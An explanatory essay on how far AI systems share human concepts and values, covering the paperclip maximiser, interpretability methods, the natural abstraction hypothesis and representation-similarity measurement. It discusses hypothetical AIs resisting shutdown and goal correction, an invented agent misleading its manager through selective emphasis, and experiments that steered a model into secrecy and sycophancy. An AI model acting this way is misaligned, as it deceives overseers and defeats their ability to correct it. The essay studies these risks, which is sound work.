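# How closely AI systems share human concepts and values, and how a misaligned AI unlike a paperclip maximiser could end human control

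## Concepts, values and the paperclip maximiser

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. For much of the field's history, writers reasoned about machines that nobody had built yet, and many assumed that such machines would have little in common with a human mind. Companies then built AI systems that learned most of what they know from text written by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can discuss loyalty, guilt or fair play in terms that people recognise.

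How reassuring this is depends on the distinction between concepts and values. A concept is a way of grouping things or situations, such as "chair" or "honesty", that a person or a model uses to predict and reason. A value is something that a person or an AI system acts to bring about, protect or respect. It is possible to have a concept without valuing what it describes. For example, a historian can understand revenge well without wanting to take it.

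### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used the image in a message to the Extropians mailing list in March 2003. A few months later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it to an academic audience in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom argued that such a machine could have an arbitrary goal, like making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. It would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

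Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the example into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. It guards its queen because queens usually help to win games, but gives her up whenever a sacrifice wins.

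The thesis depends largely on a narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Bostrom can therefore grant that a truly rational being would see that paperclips are worthless, since a machine might lack that kind of rationality and still plan superbly. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire also supports the thesis. But the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough standing desire could override any motives that beliefs supply. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

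The argument that a paperclip maximiser would be dangerous also relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any final goal is easier to reach for an agent that continues to exist, keeps that goal and has plenty of resources. A paperclip maximiser therefore has reason to avoid shutdown, prevent changes to its goal and take control of matter that people need, even without any ill will towards them.

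Few people who use the example mean it as a forecast. Petersen remarks in a footnote that no one thinks the paperclip maximiser is likely. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopaedia entry on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, explains that paperclips suited the purpose because nobody would expect such a machine and because paperclips stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

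The entry also records a dispute about the moral of the story. Many readers took it to be about a badly chosen instruction, where people ask for paperclips and get far too many. Bostrom's 2003 paper fits that reading fairly well, since its well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment. Yudkowsky has since said that the intended lesson concerned inner alignment, where people try to give a machine a sensible goal but it develops a different one that looks random from outside. The new name, "squiggle maximiser", reflects this lesson by referring to tiny molecular shapes that nobody would ask for. A machine that understands people perfectly could still have an inner alignment failure, because the failure lies in the goal it develops.

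*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that none of this applies to systems that learn from human text. According to the paper, a language model picks answers that are likely to satisfy its users. Those answers typically have to be both factually correct and morally acceptable, so the same selection process shapes the model's knowledge and values. The paper adds that such a model chooses intermediate steps because they look plausible, and would therefore avoid the paperclip scenario.

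This is a fair point about what training tends to produce, but it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom notes that the thesis implies nothing about how easy any particular mind would be to build. The paper does challenge a separate remark he made in 2012, that an AI with simple goals would be easier to create than one with human-like values. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote something close to the opposite. Summarising its researchers' work on the *persona selection model*, the company wrote that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that it would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it. But behaving like a person in conversation falls short of having a person's values, and judging how far short requires knowing how these systems are made.

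### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Developers choose a learning procedure and a body of data, and the procedure sets the weights, so developers do not write the model's knowledge into it line by line. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction), says that developers "grow" AI systems instead of designing them.

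In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* is one half and about 4.6 if *p* is one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of mostly human writing.

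Learning to predict text teaches a model more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Text is full of such passages, so training would often penalise a model that handled friendship or betrayal badly.

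Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights to favour the replies they prefer, making helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly refines one character, "the Assistant", out of the many that pre-training taught the model to simulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than a hundred experts, finds that improvements in ability since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from pre-training on human text.

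### Reading and changing what is inside

Since nobody wrote the model's concepts down, researchers have to look for them. When a model processes a word, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point *h* in a space with thousands of dimensions. A representation is a pattern in these numbers that stands for something in the model's input or reasoning. The international experts' report gives the example of an image model whose early layers pick out edges and whose deeper layers combine them into faces.

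A concept vector is a direction in that space along which activity rises when a given concept is in play. One simple way to find a vector for honesty is to run the model on many honest statements and many dishonest ones, average the activity for each group, and subtract:

*v* = mean(*h* for honest statements) − mean(*h* for dishonest statements)

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the same activity to test whether they can read certain information from it. The probe might compute a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* and output "honest" when the sum passes a threshold. A probe that works shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that tends to go with honesty in the examples, such as a hesitant tone.

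Steering tests whether a model uses a direction *v*. Researchers replace *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the push, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the direction can affect what the model does, although a large *α* may force the model into states it would never reach by itself.

Both methods need someone to name the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each *h* as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Each direction is called a feature. People then work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most, so the label is always an interpretation.

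Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a pre-trained model typically still work after post-training, which suggests that many of the model's concepts carry over. They also describe a 2024 steering experiment in which Templeton and colleagues injected features that were strongly active on passages where people were being secretive, sarcastic or sycophantic (flattering to please). The Assistant then began to behave in the same way.

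### Three questions in one

Whether an AI is human-like or alien depends on three separate questions: whether it has our concepts, whether those concepts move it to act, and whether it applies them as we would in situations unlike its training. Honesty illustrates how the answers can differ.

Current models do well at grasping the concept of honesty, and there is good reason to expect this. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, points out in the essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that current systems need to understand what people mean by "honesty" at a very early stage. A system that understands this can tell a lie from a mistake or a joke, and can recognise that a true statement may still mislead.

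A swindler can do all of that too, because foreseeing which statements a victim will believe and which will arouse suspicion takes an excellent grasp of honesty. MIRI similarly argues that an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having human values. Petersen distinguishes representations with indicative content, which register how things are, as beliefs do, from those with imperative content, which direct what to do, as desires do. "This sentence would deceive the user" is indicative. It could contribute to a decision to drop the sentence or to a decision to use it, and a probe would give the same reading in both cases. Steering provides more relevant evidence, but it shows what a representation does when researchers alter it, and the model's own use of it may differ.

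Now suppose that the system is motivated by honesty. Its developers trained it in conversations, and it avoids telling users anything false, even when a lie would earn a better rating. They then put it in charge of a company's purchasing for several months, with a weekly summary for a manager. Every sentence in the summaries is true, but the system has found that some orderings of the facts get quick approval while others bring awkward questions, and it settles on the ones that get approval. Most people would call this dishonest. The system learned its concept of honesty from single replies to single questions, where avoiding false statements was nearly all that honesty required, and that concept does not cover months of selective emphasis. Its developers might have checked thousands of conversations without finding a fault.

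The case is invented, but experiments have tested how well trained values carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained a model on a small set of chats in which the model advised people about ethical dilemmas. The company then tested it in quite different, fictional scenarios, where the model itself faced a dilemma and could act through software tools. Its rate of misconduct fell to about zero. When the researchers trained directly on scenarios like those in the test, scores on that test improved, but separate audits showed no similar improvement. Trained values can therefore carry over to new situations, but a good score on a test that resembles the training data is weak evidence that they have.

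People arguing about AI risk often shift between the three questions. Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), reconstructs the case that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its first premise is that current methods will produce AIs motivated by "a complex tangle of strange alien drives". Carlsmith is unsure that this is true, partly because pre-training makes human-like representations available for an AI's preferences to form around. Evolution is the book's main comparison, but the animals it shaped had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not aim at it. The effect of pre-training is good evidence about which concepts a model has, but it only makes human-like motives more likely, because a model can have a concept without forming preferences around it.

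### Alien at what level?

The word "alien" can be misleading because a system can be alien at one level and familiar at another. MIRI's older text *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* compares advanced AI with aircraft, which fly as birds do but cannot heal or reproduce and are built very differently. It predicts that the design of highly capable AI will look just as strange compared with a human mind.

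Language models already seem unlike people in their internal machinery. Marks and colleagues accept that the models' architecture is very different from the brain and that their training is quite unlike human learning, but they describe the overall behaviour of assistants like Claude as "shockingly human-like", including apparent frustration at a hard task. A system's concepts, or how it divides up the world, come between its machinery and its behaviour. A system might behave in familiar ways while using concepts unlike ours, and its behaviour could then differ from ours in cases that nobody had tried.

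Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words to the effect that it must not reveal its secret goal, and let the model fill in the goal. It wrote "making paperclips". The researchers find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude any such goal. They think the model was drawing on stock AI characters in the human writing it was trained on. Out of context, though, the reply could be mistaken for a sign of the alien mind in Bostrom's paper.

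### Four tests of control

Whether an AI has human values is a separate question from whether people still run their own affairs. Meaningful human control is people's practical ability to understand, refuse, correct and reverse the decisions that shape their future. The ability has to be practical because a right that nobody can use gives no control.

People need to be able to find out what an AI system decided and why, and understand it well enough to judge it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. This bias can keep people from judging a decision properly even when an explanation is available.

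*Can people refuse?* Patients who have the right to decline an AI doctor can't realistically do so if their town has no other doctor.

When people find a mistake in an AI system, they must be able to change the system or stop it. A paperclip maximiser, by design, would not allow this. MIRI argues that almost any determined goal-seeker would also resist, because changing its goal or switching it off would get in the way of its current goal. A system's speed and independence can also make correction harder, even if it doesn't resist. According to the international report, AI agents act with little supervision, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

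People cannot reverse some decisions. For example, developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights for anyone to download, as the same report observes.

The report uses "loss of control" only for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The four tests cover more cases, since most people can fail all of them while somebody remains in charge. In 2003, Bostrom was worried about a superintelligence that served only its creators or those who commissioned it. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of meaningful human control, whether or not anyone dies. The 2003 paper also gives an example of this, a few lines after the much more famous paperclip example. It describes a "false utopia" that people today might judge desirable, but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost.

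## Why AI systems might learn the concepts people use

A language model trained on human writing almost inevitably learns some human concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the stronger claim that very different learners in the same world would arrive at many of the same concepts, even without reading what people have written. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed the hypothesis and has spent years trying to formalise it mathematically. If he is right, AI systems should keep using recognisable concepts even if they come to learn less from human text. Otherwise, today's models may have familiar concepts only because they were trained on human writing, and later systems could lose them.

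### Three claims

An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary that leaves out most of the detail about a thing and keeps what helps to predict the rest of the world. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP, he gives the example of a water bottle. It contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

Wentworth's post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

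Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. This requires most details to be lost along the way. *The Plan* (2025), by Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell, gives the example of gas in a box. Every collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so an observer who is even slightly unsure how the gas started out soon has no useful information except the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. The same would apply to a person, an alien or a superintelligence. Wentworth has also proved the telephone theorem, which says that information survives over a long distance only if almost none of it is lost at any stage. The theorem doesn't imply that only a little information survives. Wentworth has admitted that he used to assume this from his intuitions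 about physics, and that it may not hold in general.

Human-compatibility means that people's everyday concepts are mostly these same summaries. This requires that the world has shaped our concepts more than the quirks of our bodies, brains and traditions have. Wentworth points out that babies can learn a word from one or two examples. A picture file of a million bits can take 2 to the power of 1,000,000 different forms, and a baby who considered every possible way of sorting such pictures into apples and non-apples would need about that many labelled examples. Babies must therefore already have a good idea of which groupings are likely to have a name. This is weaker evidence about machines, because babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who coined the words.

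Convergence means that a wide variety of minds will learn the same summaries. Good performance alone can't ensure this because, as Wentworth notes, a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and behave perfectly, with what looks like noise in between. Convergence therefore requires some pressure towards economical or robust ways of thinking, and the different minds must get similar data. Engineers have had some success in merging neural networks and grafting parts of one onto another, and Wentworth and Lorell take this as a sign that networks do converge (*Natural Latents*, 2025). Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) makes a similar claim about modern models in general.

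### When two minds must share a summary

A mind's ontology is the set of basic concepts it uses to describe the world. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) points out that a mind can have more than one. A chemist may think about a table as furniture at dinner and as molecules at work. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the worry that two theories could make the same predictions while describing the world in completely different terms. Wentworth and Lorell ask under what conditions this can't happen.

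Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the two parts of a system, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and agree on the probability of every combination of observations. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, which they infer rather than observe directly. For Alice to be certain that her variable, Λ, can be worked out from whatever variable Bob uses, Λ must meet two conditions.

The first is mediation. For someone who knows Λ, the two parts carry no further information about each other:

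P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Either part is enough on its own to work out Λ:

H(Λ | *X*₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | *X*₂) ≤ ε

Here H is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing that part, and ε is a small number, or zero in the perfect case. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an example, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

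Redundancy has a strict version, in which Λ can be recovered from any one part alone, and a looser version, in which Λ can still be recovered when any one part is missing. The two versions are the same when there are only two parts.

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, meaning an unknown long-run share of heads. Alice sees 500 flips and Bob sees another 500. If you know the bias, seeing Alice's flips doesn't help you predict Bob's, so the bias mediates between the two sets. Either set also gives a good estimate of the bias. The typical error in an estimate from *n* flips is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true bias. For 500 flips, that is at most √(0.25/500), or about 0.02. If the bias is 0.6, Alice might see 306 heads and estimate 0.61, while Bob sees 295 and estimates 0.59. They reach nearly the same summary of the coin even though they saw different flips.

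The example depends on splitting the flips into halves. One flip reveals very little about the bias, so strict redundancy fails if every flip counts as a separate part. Even 500 flips can't determine the bias exactly, so the conditions hold only approximately, for a rounded value.

Suppose that Bob remembers both the bias and the result of flip 17. His summary also mediates between the halves, but it isn't redundant, since the second half contains no information about flip 17. Bob's summary still contains Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell prove that whenever Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, Bob's determines Alice's. This is because both halves carry the information in Alice's variable, and everything the halves share has to pass through Bob's.

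They also prove the converse, that under these assumptions natural latents are the only variables with a guaranteed translation. Bob might memorise either half, flip by flip, because a complete record of one half counts as a mediator. To be sure of finding Λ in his memory either way, Alice needs each half alone to determine it, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can work out the other's.

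Small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the translation. In the paper's worked example, Carol starts with no idea of a coin's bias. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. Someone who saw only the second batch would have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knew only the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

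For AI, the theorem's most important limitation is that it shows a translation exists, but not that the translation is short or easy to find. If Bob kept the bias in encrypted form, his memory would still determine Alice's summary, but she couldn't read it without the key. Some systems also have no natural latent. In *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell accept that their results show much more about which information a mind needs than about how the mind will represent it. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner worked out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results, but also criticised the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

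### Concepts that overlap

A mind has many overlapping concepts, and Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, set out in 2025, deals with many latent variables at once. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks several questions together, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to keep the pile small. If the notebooks on fluids and animal populations both included the basics of differential equations, the pile for a visitor who asked about both would contain the same material twice, so differential equations should have their own notebook. For a series of coin flips, one notebook would hold the coin's bias and be useful for every question, while others would record the individual flips.

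The pile must contain at least as much information as the answers. If it contains exactly that much for every set of questions, the condensation is perfect. Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same data must approximately correspond. Demski explains in *Condensation and relevance* (2026) that the two learners need to agree only on the variables they start from, which could be the readings of scientific instruments. In *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. They add that condensation works well when a learner can precisely estimate the hidden variables from one or a few observations.

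An AI's concepts may not match people's one to one. According to *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), two learners' concepts match one to one if different concepts depend on clearly different sets of observations. Otherwise, each of one learner's concepts follows from a small group of the other's. In a picture of a tree, for example, it is hard to learn the shape of the whole tree without looking at its large branches, so the concepts of the tree and its branches depend on overlapping observations. If honesty were like this, an AI might have three or four concepts where people have one. Translation would still be possible, but a researcher who looked for a single "honesty" direction could miss part of the concept.

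Demski points out that condensation ignores how much computation is needed, and that some data have no perfect condensation, even approximately. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples than the dice he uses. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) shows that a learner can identify hidden concepts by comparing classes of observations, provided the classes are diverse enough. All these theorems make convergence more plausible, but we have to measure real networks to find out how far they meet the theorems' conditions.

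### Alignment by default

Trees are also the main example in *Alignment By Default* (2020), where Wentworth asks whether ordinary machine learning could produce an AI with human values without a breakthrough in safety. He puts the chance at about 10%.

A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain the trees, but nothing in it would identify which molecules made up a tree. A molecular simulation of people would likewise contain their values without giving you a way to locate them. Yet neural networks trained only for prediction often have a single neuron, or a single direction, that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that tracking every molecule would take too much computation, so a network relies on natural abstractions.

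Human values are messy, since evolution assembled them from whatever happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth argues that a concept can be natural even when the things it describes are messy. Trees have messy biology, but the concept "tree" is natural because it captures what you can learn about other trees from one tree. He expected "human" to be natural in the same way, and thought that people have values much as trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

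Developers would then train the system on feedback about what people want. This feedback is an imperfect stand-in for human values because it includes the raters' mistakes, and a system that learned to predict those mistakes would score better than one that pursued the values themselves. Wentworth hoped that the feedback might be too noisy for the system to learn how the raters go wrong, yet accurate enough for human values to help predict it. The system could then score well most easily by using the representation of values it already had. He acknowledged that there might be no such level of noise, and gave this step a 10–20% chance of working. He thought the most likely failure was that training would optimise the system to appear to do what people wanted.

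Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, which fits his overall figure of about 10%. He halved that figure for the long term, when AI systems would be designing their successors. Most of his doubt was therefore about whether an AI that knew human values would care about them.

Wentworth has since said that the 70% was about the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, and he raised it to at least 85%. People care about trees, windows and trousers, and hardly ever about quantum fluctuations. He is less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction. The distinction matters because a model could have a concept for everything a person cares about and still have no simple representation of how that person would weigh those things against each other.

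### A mind that thinks in quantum fields

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and would not build its thoughts from the concepts we use. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) traces most of their disagreement about AI risk to this point. Wentworth agrees that a 99% chance of doom is reasonable if natural abstraction fails, meaning that AIs don't learn the concepts people use. Then even an AI that cared about keeping "humans" around would mean its own category by the word, and might replace us with something that fitted the category and used fewer resources. He gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

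In the discussion under the post, Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, described an AI that predicts everything by simulating quantum fields. It could hold a conversation by calculating what would happen after each sound its loudspeaker might make, without using a concept like "question" or "person". One commenter objected that such an AI could surely work out what people mean by "company" or "accept", just as a physicist can still solve school mechanics problems. Another replied that this works only while there is a person whose reactions the AI can predict. When the AI acts with nobody present to judge, "would a human accept this?" has to refer to some stand-in within its own model. The stand-in may have matched human judgement in training only because a human was present.

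The worry about the stand-in applies to any AI that acts without supervision, but the example of the quantum-field machine exaggerates it. Nobody could run such a simulation, and the participant who defended the example accepted this. A mind with limited resources must summarise, and this need is supposed to produce natural abstractions. Language models also start from words, which people have already sorted by human concepts. Another commenter added that an AI that didn't understand our concepts couldn't read our science books, so it would have to rediscover science through slow experiments.

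Wentworth expects AI systems to use some concepts that people don't yet have but could learn. He makes an exception for very large computers, which might handle abstractions too big to fit in a human brain.

### Love, effort and other inside concepts

Yudkowsky replied to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* with a milder view than the one he had published in 2022. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and much less in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One of his examples is "easy to understand". An AI with nothing like effort might lack that concept and instead sort problems by which of several methods solves them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. He also guessed that he and Wentworth disagree more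 about whether developers can reliably aim an AI at a concept it does have. Wentworth doubted that they disagree more there, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to achieve this either.

The point about reflective concepts is a good one, though it fits love better than trees. *What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that love and laughter are more complex to learn for a mind without the brain circuits behind them, and that kindness and honour may also be less natural than they seem to us. Another contributor to the discussion with Yudkowsky observed that people care a great deal about their own feelings and about having some control over their futures. An AI that only wanted less blue in the universe would hardly need to think about minds.

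The main reply is that an AI can model human values and ways of thinking without sharing them. What people do depends on what they value, so an efficient model of anything closely tied to human behaviour should represent those values fairly explicitly. It should even represent values that people profess but don't act on, since these affect what they say. By the same reasoning, a person who doesn't think like the members of an extraterrestrial species could still learn what they find easy to understand.

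This reply has limits, because love may not meet both conditions for a natural latent. A mother's behaviour towards her son this year and her behaviour in ten years' time would each give good evidence of whether she loves him, so redundancy roughly holds. Mediation is more doubtful, because money, health and habit also connect the two periods. A system that predicts people well would probably represent something like love, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that its concept would have the same boundaries as ours. The system also wouldn't need to use the concept when thinking about anything other than people. *What Values May an AI Learn?* also raises the possibility of an AI that understands human concepts but does most of its reasoning with others.

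### Differences between cultures

People don't all use the same concepts. A comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* calls the strong form of the hypothesis "pretty much false" because abstractions differ between languages, cultures and even academic fields. These differences arise even though human brains are nearly identical, and an AI will differ from us far more than we differ from one another.

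People's concepts differ partly because they have different data. A culture that has never met snow may have no concept of it, but Wentworth expects its members to recognise snow as a distinct thing as soon as they see some. The stronger version of the hypothesis is that there is a single correct set of concepts. The weaker version is that there is a limited range of useful concepts and each culture picks some of them, so an AI that learned widely enough would probably acquire ours. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar middle position, observing that many cultures have arrived at something like "water" but that the boundaries of concepts move as explanations compete.

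These replies work less well for values. Wentworth says that cultural differences are the main kind of argument that makes him doubt whether human values are a natural abstraction. A model trained on a wide range of text might learn what "honour" means in each of a hundred societies. It would then have many human concepts of honour, and it could not work out which one to act on just by being good at prediction.

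## Measuring whether AI and human representations agree

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks with different designs and training data should organise the same objects in ways similar to each other and to people. Researchers have tested both predictions, but the results depend heavily on how they measure similarity, and correcting the usual measures has removed part of the evidence that models agree.

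### Comparing two representation spaces

Two networks' numbers can't be compared directly. One network may use 1,000 coordinates for the point that stands for "dog" while another uses 4,000. Even two networks with the same design and data will usually put "dog" in different places if they start from different random weights. But the relations between points can still match, so that dogs are close to wolves and far from lorries in both networks.

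To compare these relations, researchers give both networks the same *n* items. Within each network, they compute a similarity for every pair of items, often the dot product, which multiplies the matching coordinates of the two points and adds the results. This gives each network an *n* × *n* similarity matrix, or kernel, and the two matrices are the same size even if the networks aren't. When one network handles only pictures and the other only text, researchers can give the first network pictures and the second their captions.

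Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two matrices as wholes. Researchers first centre each set of points by subtracting its average. If *A* and *B* are the resulting similarity matrices, then

CKA = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *A*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *B*ᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of items, including each item paired with itself. The score is 1 if one matrix is a scaled copy of the other. Suppose a network with a single dimension places "dog" at 1, "wolf" at 1 and "car" at −2. A network that places them at 3, 3 and −6 scores 1 against it, because the grouping is the same. A network that places "dog" and "car" at 1 and "wolf" at −2 scores only 0.25.

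Another measure, shared nearest neighbours, uses much less of the matrix because distances only determine which items count as neighbours. For each item, researchers list the *k* closest other items in each network and calculate the fraction that the two lists share. They then average this fraction over all the items. If *k* is 10 and three neighbours of a lighthouse photo appear on both lists, the photo scores 0.3.

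### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They expect this even when the networks have different data, tasks and kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis is that pictures and text are like those shadows, and that a capable enough network infers the reality behind them.

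Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a varied set of visual tasks had similar representations, while weaker models differed more from one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to images that the vision models also represented as similar.

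Their explanation is that as a network takes on more tasks, fewer representations work for all of them. They also proved that, in an idealised world, learners that pick up which observations tend to occur together end up with the same kernel, whichever sense they use. The proof assumes that every sense captures everything about the underlying events, which real senses don't. A photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example. Agreement should therefore depend on how much information the two inputs share, and it did rise when the captions were more detailed.

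The match between language and vision models was only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement hidden by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain. They also expected the hypothesis to hold only for systems that do many tasks, since a specialised system may find shortcuts.

### How larger networks inflate the scores

Much of the evidence for convergence consists of scores that rise as models become larger and more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of these scores rise with model size even when the representations have nothing in common.

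One cause is width, the number of dimensions *d* in a representation. Suppose that two networks produce random, unrelated points for the same *n* items. An item is always similar to itself, so both similarity matrices have large numbers on the diagonal, and CKA counts this as agreement. If each coordinate has a typical size of 1, an item's similarity to itself is about *d*, while its similarity to any other item is typically only about √*d*, and as likely to be negative as positive. In the top line of the formula, the *n* diagonal entries contribute about *nd*², and the rest roughly cancel out. In the bottom line, squaring removes the signs, so the other entries add about *n*²*d*. This gives

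CKA for unrelated data ≈ *nd*² / (*nd*² + *n*²*d*) = *d* / (*n* + *d*)

With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 items, two sets of random noise get a CKA score of about 0.5. With 4,000 dimensions they score 0.8. The dimensions of a real network are correlated, so it behaves as if it had fewer of them and its chance score is lower, but the score still depends on width. Gröger and colleagues prove that this also affects networks that do have something in common. For a fixed number of items, CKA can approach 1 as width grows, even if the true agreement stays the same.

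The shared-neighbour score depends much less on the width of the representations. If two sets of points are unrelated, each of the other *n* − 1 items is equally likely to be among an item's *k* nearest neighbours, so the expected score is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width. The comparison of language and vision models used 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, so the score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The actual score of 0.16 is well above that, but it still means that the models disagreed about more than eight of every ten neighbours.

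Networks with more layers can also appear more similar by chance. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 100.

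The correction is to measure what chance would produce and use that as the zero point. Researchers shuffle the items in one network, so that a picture of a dog might now go with a caption about a bridge, and compute the score again. They repeat this many times and find a threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

where *s* is the original score, and it is set to zero if *s* is below *τ*. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. To correct for depth as well, researchers apply the same shuffle to every layer, take the best match each time and compare the real best match with those.

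Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA limited to the distances between close neighbours showed no agreement after the correction. The researchers concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how close those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's pupil, who wrote about relations between things. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because two networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

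### Structure or geometry

Gröger and colleagues described what survives as local agreement. But measuring shared neighbours differs from CKA in two ways, because it considers only nearby items and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examines which difference matters.

Comparing two models' minimum spanning trees measures agreement across the whole space, still without comparing distances. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, like the shortest set of roads that joins every town on a map. For *n* items, each tree has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of these that the two trees share. After the same correction for chance, this score also generally rose with the models' capacity, so agreement about which items are related extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

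The researchers then required the distances to agree as well. They gave each shared link a weight of

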